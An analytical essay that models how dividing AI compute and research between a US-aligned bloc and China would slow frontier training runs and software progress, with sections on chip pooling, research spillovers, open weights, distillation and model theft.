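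Suppose that no developer can ever use more than half of the compute within its reach, and that OpenAI's stock keeps quadrupling while everyone's total triples. Restricted to the US-aligned bloc, OpenAI would hit the limit after 4.9 years. If it could also use chips in China, it would take 5.3 years. In general, the boundary brings the limit forward by

ln(1/s) ÷ ln(developer's yearly growth factor ÷ bloc's yearly growth factor)

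With s at 90%, that is a little over four months, and with s at 75%, it is exactly a year. The boundary has no effect on the developer's compute until the developer reaches the limit, after which its compute grows only as fast as the bloc's.

Once developers have no more chips to take over, growth in the largest training run would fall from fourfold a year to 2.7-fold, the rate at which the US-aligned chip stock grows. That would take 0.17 OOM a year off the frontier speed, much more than the split itself would, because the bloc's growth differs from the world's by only about 0.01 OOM a year. Epoch AI calculates that developers at that point could keep quadrupling training compute only if spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The size of the bloc's economy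 would then matter directly, because the extra money would have to come out of its output.

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, with world compute growing 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share growing 1.5-fold. The leader's rising share would account for a third of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The forecast of the share has held up well so far. Dean gave the leader 9% of world compute for the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents are 8.7% of the 20 million sold by the end of that year. World compute grew faster than Dean expected.

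Dean's figures imply that the leader's training uses 2.4% of the world's chips in early 2025 and 5% in 2026. This fraction then falls to 3.6% by the end of 2027, even though the leader's share of world compute keeps rising, from 6% to 18%. It falls because the company moves chips from training to research experiments as AI systems take over more of the research. If Dean is right about this shift, the largest training run could grow more slowly than world compute even as one developer gains a larger share of it.

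### Pooling chips within a bloc

A government could also merge its developers' chips into one project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, examine an American project that spends about $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo program at its peak. They conclude that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest run when they wrote. Most of that increase comes from buying more and better chips. Merging existing chips alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, which they equate with about a year of normal growth.

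More recent figures broadly support that multiple. The project would have 3.5 times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 if it pooled the compute of all five American developers, and 8.3 times if it pooled every operating chip in the US-aligned bloc. The table compares these gains with the losses from a split.

| Change | Effect on the largest run, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| Leading bloc has 90% of world compute instead of all of it | −0.05 |
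| Leading bloc has 75% | −0.125 |
| Leading bloc has 50% | −0.30 |
| OpenAI pools its chips with the other four developers | +0.55 |
| OpenAI gets every operating chip in the US-aligned bloc | +0.92 |
| A developer raises its largest run from 5% to 20% of its compute | +0.60 |

The gains assume that the project devotes the same fraction of its chips to the run as OpenAI does. Taking every chip in the bloc would also mean switching off services for paying customers, so that row is an upper limit. Like a constant share, pooling changes the size of the largest run but not its long-term growth rate. The run jumps once and then grows at the same rate as the bloc's total compute, because there are no more rivals' chips to add.

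Only a few companies would have to take part. The five largest US cloud companies own nearly 80% of the US-aligned stock. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The chips wouldn't all have to be in one place. An earlier Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimates that a network of data centers across the United States could support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP if the connections between them were fast enough. The low end is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run.

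Electricity may be a tighter limit than Berg and Ho suggest. They expected the United States to have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, but the whole US-aligned bloc probably passed that number around the middle of 2026. They calculated that those chips would need only 7.4 gigawatts, partly because they assumed 40% utilisation and steadily improving efficiency. At the present world average of 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the same chips would need 19 gigawatts.

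Pooling chips in China could matter more, because it could change which bloc leads. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so no comparable figure exists for the largest Chinese one. But the chips inside China at the end of 2025 totaled about 2 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 1.6 million were in operation. OpenAI alone was using slightly more than that. If China had pooled all its chips while American developers stayed separate, the largest project in each bloc would have had roughly equal compute, despite the American bloc's nine-to-one advantage overall.

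Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 China will still have about 13% of world compute but will devote 90% of it to a single national effort, while the leading American company will have 20% of the world total. The US-aligned bloc would then have nearly 7 times as much compute as the Chinese bloc, but its largest project would have only 1.7 times as much as China's.

On paper, a pooled Chinese project that put 20% of its compute into one run would have used 3.7 times as much compute as an OpenAI run that used 5% of OpenAI's. But Chinese companies made nearly half of the pooled chips, and developers have struggled to train large models on Chinese-made chips. The opportunity may also be passing. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, it will reach 7 million H100 equivalents, against a central estimate of 4 million for all of China. If each bloc pooled its chips, the largest projects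 would differ by about as much as the blocs do, so the maximum rule could apply to whole blocs.

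## Software progress when research is divided

The comparison by chips alone assumed that both blocs had the same software. If they stop sharing research, each bloc's algorithms improve only through its own work, and the leader loses access to the other bloc's discoveries. This loss is greatest if the blocs start with identical software and nothing passes between them after the split. In practice, papers, models and people would still cross the border, so this case sets an upper limit on the loss.

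Let R be the world's research input and s the leading bloc's share of it. The research law that GATE uses then becomes

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (s × R)^λ

for the leading bloc. (The two-bloc results below are derivations from this law and others like it, and their authors do not report them.)

### The first years after a split

On the day of the split, S is the same as it would have been without the split, so the rate of software progress changes only by the factor s^λ. If the leading bloc has 75% of the research and λ is 0.4, its software improves 0.89 times as fast as an undivided world's. With 90% of the research, the factor is 0.96. Progress slows by less than the loss of research because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

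The value of 0.4 comes from data on the chess program Stockfish, and *GATE* uses it for human research labour. For research spending, the model uses 0.14, which gives a factor of 0.96 for a 75% share. Its table of software inputs lists 0.0625 instead, apparently a misprint, which would give 0.98.

### The long run

This slowdown fades if research input keeps growing. A bloc that has discovered less has easier discoveries left, so its growth rate rises back towards the one-world rate, but its software stays at a lower level. Steady growth requires S^φ to rise in proportion to research input raised to the power λ, so S is proportional to research input raised to λ/φ, which is r, the returns to research. Multiplying research input by s therefore multiplies software by s^r.

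If a bloc has a 75% share and r is 1.25, Davidson's value, its software settles at about 0.70 times the one-world level. This is a loss of 0.16 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or nearly four months of progress at 0.5 OOM a year, on top of the loss in training compute. With a 90% share, its software settles at 0.88 times the one-world level, a loss of about six weeks.

| Research input | λ | r | Early growth, 75% share | Early growth, 90% share | Long-run software, 75% share | Long-run software, 90% share |
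|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending (GATE) | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Yearly research effort | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Cumulative spending (Davidson) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The last row uses the simple rule in Davidson's 2023 summary, in which each doubling of cumulative research spending yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. This is equivalent to a λ of 1, without the full model's penalty for parallel work. The bloc ends at the same level as in the middle row but reaches it sooner because it slows down more at the start.

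The software gap caused by dividing research can take more than a decade to reach its full size. Suppose research input grows 25% a year, as Davidson assumes after investors wake up to AI, with λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32. A bloc with 75% of the research then has software 13% below the one-world level after five years and 20% below after ten, and the gap eventually approaches 30%. After five years, its software still grows only 0.93 times as fast as it would in one world. A takeoff lasting three to five years would end before growth recovered, so the division would look like a growth effect throughout, even though it is formally a level effect.

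The software growth rates that modelers use don't already include the losses from dividing research, because they come from years when researchers in both blocs could read much of each other's work. The starting size of the largest training run, by contrast, already reflects the fact that companies can't use each other's chips. If software has a ceiling, a bloc with less research would reach the same ceiling later, and the gap between the blocs would eventually close. GATE's default ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level.

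### When AI systems do the research

So far research input has grown for reasons unconnected with the quality of a bloc's software. That changes once AI systems do the research. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a bloc can run, so research input is proportional to S × Q. The law becomes

growth of S = g₀ × s^λ × S^(λ−φ)

where g₀ is the growth rate in an undivided world at the start, when S is 1, and s is now the bloc's share of the chips. If λ is larger than φ, each improvement speeds up the next, and the formula reaches infinity after

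1 ÷ [(λ − φ) × g₀ × s^λ] years

A split therefore multiplies the time to runaway growth by s^(−λ). With λ at 0.4, this factor is about 1.12 for a share s of 75% and 1.04 for a share of 90%.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) provide a plausible starting speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates AI progress after AI has fully automated AI research, with compute held constant. Their median guess is that software would at first improve 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. If software progress starts at 8 times GATE's 70% a year, with λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, runaway growth is 2.2 years away in an undivided world and 2.5 years away for a bloc with 75% of the chips.

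Software can't become infinite, and Davidson and Houlden assume that it would hit its limits after another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement. The bloc would still take 12% longer to reach any level of software below those limits, because at each level it progresses s^λ times as fast as the undivided world would. This also holds if λ is below φ and there is no runaway growth.

A smaller share has such different consequences in the two cases because worse software reduces the number of researchers only when AI systems do the research. When people do the research, a bloc that falls behind has easier discoveries left and just as many researchers as before, so it can recover the one-world growth rate, and its shortfall stops widening. When AI systems do it and λ is above φ, the loss of researchers outweighs the advantage of easier discoveries, and the bloc slips further behind. In the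 example above, the bloc's software is behind the undivided world's by a factor of 1.5 after six months, 2.9 after a year and 12 after eighteen months, though each of these gaps corresponds to the same 12% delay.

Growth in the chip stock shortens the leading bloc's delay. If chips increased 2.7-fold a year, the undivided world would reach runaway growth in 1.6 years and the leading bloc in 1.7, a delay of about seven weeks instead of the fourteen with a fixed stock. The split slows the follower much more. With a fixed stock and no transfers between blocs, a bloc with a ninth of the leader's chips would take 2.4 times as long as the leader to reach each level of software.

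### Money, researchers and experiments

The share s can refer to money, researchers or chips, and a bloc may have a different share of each. GATE measures research input only in money, so a chip shortage doesn't directly slow research in the model.

Davidson and Houlden use two inputs:

research input = (cognitive labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α)

Cognitive labour, the work of devising better algorithms, rises in proportion to S once AI has taken it over. Compute for experiments to test the ideas stays fixed in the simulation. The commentator Karthik Tadepalli uses a version that Ryan Greenblatt proposed, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With these exponents, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if compute doesn't grow.

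Under Greenblatt's formula, a bloc with 75% of both the world's researchers and its R&D compute would at first progress 0.75 times as fast as an undivided world, since the exponents add up to 1. If it had 75% of the compute but kept all the researchers, it would progress 0.88 times as fast. A leading bloc with 90% of the compute but only 70% of the researchers (an invented figure) would progress 0.78 times as fast. As AI systems replaced people, this bloc's share of the labour would rise towards its share of the chips, and the split would slow it less.

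A fixed supply of experiments also makes runaway growth harder. Software progress then accelerates only if λ × α exceeds φ, or equivalently if r × α exceeds 1. With r at 1.25 and α at 0.55, the product is 0.69, so progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden estimate this product directly, though they call it r. They adjust the historical evidence for limited compute, but also for AI researchers becoming smarter over time, and get a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give acceleration about a 60% chance.

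In both formulas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, which Davidson and Houlden call an important assumption. In the 2023 model, by contrast, compute for experiments limits how far extra AI researchers can raise research input. If experiments had a weight of 45% and were as hard to replace as Davidson assumes for tasks in the wider economy, unlimited AI researchers would raise research input only about fivefold. Beyond that point, research input would be proportional to chips, and a bloc could gain nothing from better or more numerous researchers.

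### How far experiments limit progress

The most direct recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

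In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would count against the idea that experiments tightly limit progress, but outsiders can't check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

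Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that R&D compute, not training compute, is what needs to be ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stays constant, but only twice as much if R&D compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives and on assumed exponents, so it is better evidence of how much experiments could matter than of how much they did.

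The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance was the main cause of the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar single jump in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training method later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence about the role of either labour or experiments.

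Other evidence comes from training small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The largest run used 10^19 operations, which one H100 at full speed could perform in less than three hours, so a bloc with few chips could run many such tests.

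The AI company Magic has tried to make up for a shortage of chips through research. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its models match the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. The models were compared on predicting unseen code, research papers and mathematics, and the compute saving ranged from 45-fold on papers to 127-fold on mathematics. If the rate of software progress scales with R&D compute to the power of 0.45, a company with a hundredth of a rival's R&D compute and equal labour should progress only about an eighth as fast. Magic seems to have done better than that, at least against developers of open-weight models. However, it also had access to everything other laboratories had published, which a bloc would not have after a complete split.

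Small experiments are less useful if an algorithm works well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input. In its hypothetical example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in one of 10^25 FLOP. Software efficiency then depends partly on the size of the training run, so a bloc with smaller runs gains less from the same ideas. On those numbers, a leader that loses a quarter of its compute also loses only 0.014 orders of magnitude (OOM) of software efficiency, while a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute is 0.11 OOM less efficient than the leader.

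More seriously, scale dependence inflates estimates of r, because researchers measured past efficiency gains while training runs were growing. Davidson suggests testing the new algorithms at the old scale and thinks the correction would be small. In another invented example, the measured gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which reduces the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter and would lower an r of 1.25 to 0.95. Most central estimates of r are so close to 1 that a correction of that size could determine whether growth runs away.

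### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new kind of evidence on the pace of progress, its internal measurements of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the measurements and proposed that developers use perplexity as a common yardstick. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

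This does not mean that software efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss also depends on training compute, and OpenAI's base models had hardly improved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 had little difference in loss from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The earlier slope therefore understates how fast software was improving, which exaggerates the break.

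In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't require any speed-up in research. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described the March 2026 model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those years, so it could then increase compute several times in quick succession. Nine months at the new rate lower log-perplexity by 0.117, nearly twice as much as the preceding three years did. Averaged over the full three and three-quarter years, the total gain is 0.049 a year, about 2.2 times the old slope instead of 7.

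The measurements could be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which might affect the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Broader indices of capability show no matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesised in a December research note that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

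### Which exponents are in doubt

Davidson's 2023 calibration was too slow even without the 2026 data. He assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which he called conservative. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three newer estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 6 to 8 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the source of one of these estimates, starts from the falling price of running models at a given level of performance. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it attributes about a threefold gain a year to algorithms. As a continuous growth rate, that is four times Davidson's.

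A higher growth rate alone would only require a larger θ. An acceleration tests the exponents, because the law implies that

change in the log of the growth rate = λ × growth of research input − φ × growth of S

Suppose software efficiency triples during a year in which the pace of progress doubles, as METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests it might. With GATE's λ of 0.14 and φ of 0.32, research spending would have to rise about 1,700-fold that year. With λ at 0.4 and the same φ, research input would have to rise 14-fold. With λ at 1, and φ at 0.8 to keep r at 1.25, it would have to rise fivefold. A company whose stock of chips grows 2.6-fold while its software triples can run nearly eight times as many AI researchers and 2.6 times as many experiments, so a fivefold rise in a mixture of the two is conceivable, but a 1,700-fold rise in spending is not.

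GATE's λ for software is therefore the most doubtful number, unless the acceleration was a one-off like the late arrival of reasoning models. Taken at face value, the sevenfold break in OpenAI's loss would require an implausibly large rise in research input, about 17-fold in a year even with λ at 1 and more than 300-fold with λ at 0.4. Delayed scaling better explains most of that break, so the break is weak evidence about either exponent.

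The newer figures also leave r uncertain, because the estimate depends on which research input is counted. A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If software efficiency triples each year while research labour grows 20% (Davidson's figure for the years before wake-up), r is about 5.5. If the relevant input is compute and it grows 2.6-fold a year, r is 1.15. Combining the two inputs using Greenblatt's exponents gives an r of about 2. At that value, a bloc with 75% of the research would have software at 0.56 times the one-world level under a permanent split, instead of 0.70.

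A larger λ would also increase the early losses. When software efficiency triples each year, it adds 0.48 OOM a year to the frontier speed. With GATE's λ, a bloc with 90% of the research would at first lose less than 0.01 OOM a year from a complete split. With λ at 1, it would lose 0.05 OOM a year, and a bloc with 75% would lose 0.12.

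## How algorithms and models pass between the blocs

If nothing crosses the border, a bloc with 90% of the world's research ends up about six weeks behind where an undivided world would be. In practice a great deal crosses it. Researchers publish papers and change employers, companies release models for anyone to download, and rivals copy or steal what nobody releases. A two-bloc model can represent this traffic with two links, one between the blocs' research efforts and one between their levels of software. (Both links, and the results calculated from them, are derivations.)

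### Research that advances both blocs

The first link adds part of the other bloc's research to each bloc's own:

research input of bloc 1 = R₁ + σ × R₂

research input of bloc 2 = R₂ + σ × R₁

If the spillover σ is 1, each bloc's research input equals the world total, R₁ + R₂, and GATE's research law gives both blocs the software growth of an undivided world. If σ is 0, each bloc has only its own discoveries. For values in between, a leader with share s of the world's research progresses as though its share were s + σ(1 − s). Its long-run software level is this effective share raised to the power r, the returns to research. The table assumes that the leader does 90% of the research and that r is 1.25.

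| Spillover, σ | Leader's software (one world = 1) | Follower's software (one world = 1) | Gap between them, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A spillover of σ = 0.25 more than quadruples the follower's software but raises the leader's by only about 3%, because the leader has little to learn from a bloc a ninth of its size. σ could also differ by direction. As long as the larger bloc stays ahead, only the flow from follower to leader affects frontier speed. The flow from leader to follower, which gets most of the public attention, determines how far behind the follower is.

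Duplicated discoveries reduce what the second bloc adds. For illustration, suppose 100 improvements are within reach in a year, and the leader finds 60 of them and the follower 20, each searching independently. On average, 12 of the follower's 20 are already among the leader's 60. Full sharing therefore gives the leader 8 new improvements, a gain of 13% instead of the 33% it would get with no overlap. A λ below 1 already allows for some duplication, but people who can't see each other's unfinished work probably duplicate more, and a follower that spends its time reproducing the leader's methods adds even less. A modeler can represent both effects with a lower σ from the follower to the leader.

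In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that technology improves faster where more people live, since each person has some chance of inventing something. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provided a test by cutting several regions off from one another. Kremer used population density as a measure of technology because, in his model, better techniques feed more people, who then invent more. By about 1500, the Old World had roughly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, the same order as their land areas. AI systems that do research would create a similar loop. But Kremer's regions were apart for some ten thousand years and differed in climate and crops, while the AI blocs shared most of their science until recently. His evidence supports the claim that small isolated groups discover less, but it doesn't show how much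 a few years of partial separation would slow progress.

*Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991), by Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer, considers the reverse case, in which two identical economies join. In one version of the model, researchers use skilled labour and existing knowledge. Trade in goods alone leaves long-run growth unchanged, but sharing ideas raises it because every researcher can build on both economies' discoveries. In the other version, research uses purchased equipment, and trade in goods is enough to raise growth. AI research resembles both versions because it needs ideas and chips. Rivera-Batiz and Romer assume that each discovery makes later ones proportionately easier, so a larger research community produces permanently faster growth. The analogy fails here because further gains become harder in GATE, so joining two blocs raises the level of software without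 permanently raising its growth. The paper's two economies are also equal in size, so each benefits far more from joining than a bloc that already has 90% of the research would.

### Closing part of the gap each year

The second link treats the leader's software as something to copy. Let κ be the fraction of the software gap that the follower closes each year, and measure everything in orders of magnitude:

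change in gap = leader's growth − follower's own growth − κ × gap

The gap settles where the follower copies as much each year as the leader pulls ahead:

long-run gap = (leader's growth − follower's own growth) ÷ κ

For example, if the leader's software triples each year (0.48 OOM), the follower's own research adds 0.2 OOM a year and κ is 0.5, the gap settles at 0.56 OOM. That would add nearly seven months to the follower's lag if the frontier as a whole advances 1 OOM a year. Unlike spillover, this link leaves the leader's progress unchanged.

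The idea comes from Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, whose *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) assumes that a country's technology improves in proportion to its distance from the best available, and faster if its people are better educated. A less educated country ends up growing as fast as the frontier but permanently below it. (They measured the gap in levels instead of orders of magnitude.) In their model, the frontier advances by itself, its knowledge is open to everyone, and an imitator can never overtake it. An AI leader, however, can restrict access to what it discovers. A follower also needs chips as well as educated people to use what it learns, and it could take the lead with research of its own.

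A small gap today therefore doesn't show how well the follower would do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States. The derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, copied outputs, purchased training environments, returning staff, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models. They ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. In the example above, a leader that stopped improving would lose its software lead in less than two years if copying continued, but only after 2.8 years if the follower had to rely on its own research.

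### Publications

In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers". Publishing an idea gives the multiplier to everybody. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, spread this way. By the time of the interview, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published few detailed architecture papers for about two years. Heim complained that this was the worst of both worlds, since American researchers could no longer read the work while foreign hackers might still steal it.

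Papers may now carry more useful detail from China to the United States than in the other direction. China accounts for 41% of top AI papers, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller rivals as easily as the rivals copy them. It credits DeepSeek with innovations including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

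How much the leader would lose without Chinese papers depends on how we measure China's share of the world's research. If it is 10%, as China's share of chips suggests, the long-run loss is six weeks. If it is 41%, as a count of papers suggests, the leader's software falls to about 0.52 times the one-world level, a loss of 0.29 OOM, or seven months at 0.5 OOM a year. The 41% figure is surely too high, because it leaves out everything that American companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI credits scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern form of the language model to OpenAI and Google. Still, China's share of chips probably understates its contribution to the ideas that both blocs can read.

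A company that keeps its methods secret still shows others what is possible when it releases a system. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. They knew only the outline of its design, and their version scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

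Copying an idea still takes time and chips. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently still need to test things despite spillovers. Research on other industries also finds partial spillovers. Epoch AI cites a finding that when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. This can't be converted into a value of σ, but it gives little reason to think that a rival's research could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

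### Open weights

A company that releases a model's weights (its parameters) gives away the result of the training run and some of the method. Chinese companies now supply many of the strongest open models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and promised to release the weights eleven days later.

Within China, open weights make it less of a disadvantage to have many small developers. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek provides a base model close to the frontier and that other Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, several companies benefit from one large pretraining run, and China gets more from its compute than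 the division among companies would suggest.

Chinese open weights also reach the United States. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the technology investor Sequoia Capital, describes a loop in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from American models and release open weights, which Western companies then legally post-train for their own products. Sequoia regrets that American developers don't offer a direct route to those capabilities. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Epoch AI warns that this overstates their overall popularity, since most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

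An American company that builds on a Chinese model mainly saves money. It avoids the cost of pretraining and gets a model that it can modify. A leading developer gains much less, because it has little use for weights that are months behind its own. It can learn from the methods behind them, but it mostly gets those from technical papers anyway. A two-bloc takeoff model should therefore count this trade mainly as an increase in the economic output of each chip, with only a small addition to σ.

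Either side could close this channel. The German broadcaster DW reported after Kimi K3's announcement that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. By the reasoning above, a ban would raise costs for American users but barely slow the largest training run. Chinese companies may also stop releasing their best work. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024 while opening most of the others.

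### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer that can't download a rival's model can still distil it by sending it questions and training on the answers. (Strictly speaking, distillation uses the larger model's full set of probabilities and not just its final text.)

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy group SCSP, lists the alleged exchanges with Claude: at least 28.8 million by operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges involved roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's own counts, which nobody has independently verified.

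The volumes matter because distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, Alibaba's alleged exchanges would total 288 billion tokens, about 70 times as many as the R1 transfer used. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges would total only 1.5 billion, so Claude's answers probably don't explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

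Estimates of how much compute distillation saves are rough. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by orders of magnitude on mathematics problems. Such large gains on single tests don't carry over to everything a model does. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. Smaller student models, the ones trained on a stronger model's outputs, gain less. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

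Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the US to distillation and loopholes in export controls, and it has a commercial and political interest in that explanation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to start training a reasoning model but are not the main source of Chinese progress. Reinforcement learning supports this view, since a model learning by trial and error needs its own tasks and compute. SCSP, which is alarmed by distillation, also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that a narrowing gap in scores doesn't show what caused it.

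In the equations, distillation raises κ but does not change σ, because it produces no discoveries that the leader could use. American companies can limit distillation by restricting access to their best models. Qi Ruifeng (2026) argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that they are already trying to do this, and that Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own models, compute and data.

### People and theft

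Researchers carry knowledge that papers leave out, and higher pay draws them towards the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes hiring a rival's staff as a slow and expensive way for know-how to spread among American companies. Staff who return to China take knowledge with them, but nobody seems to have measured how much. This channel probably raises σ towards the leader, and each researcher who leaves the follower also reduces R₂.

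Theft could transfer far more at once. A frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips to train, but the result is a file of at most a few terabytes, and whoever steals it can skip the training run. If the follower stole the leader's newest model once a year and learned nothing in between, its lag would grow from zero just after each theft to twelve months just before the next, with an average of six months. The follower would still need its own chips to run the model for customers or researchers.

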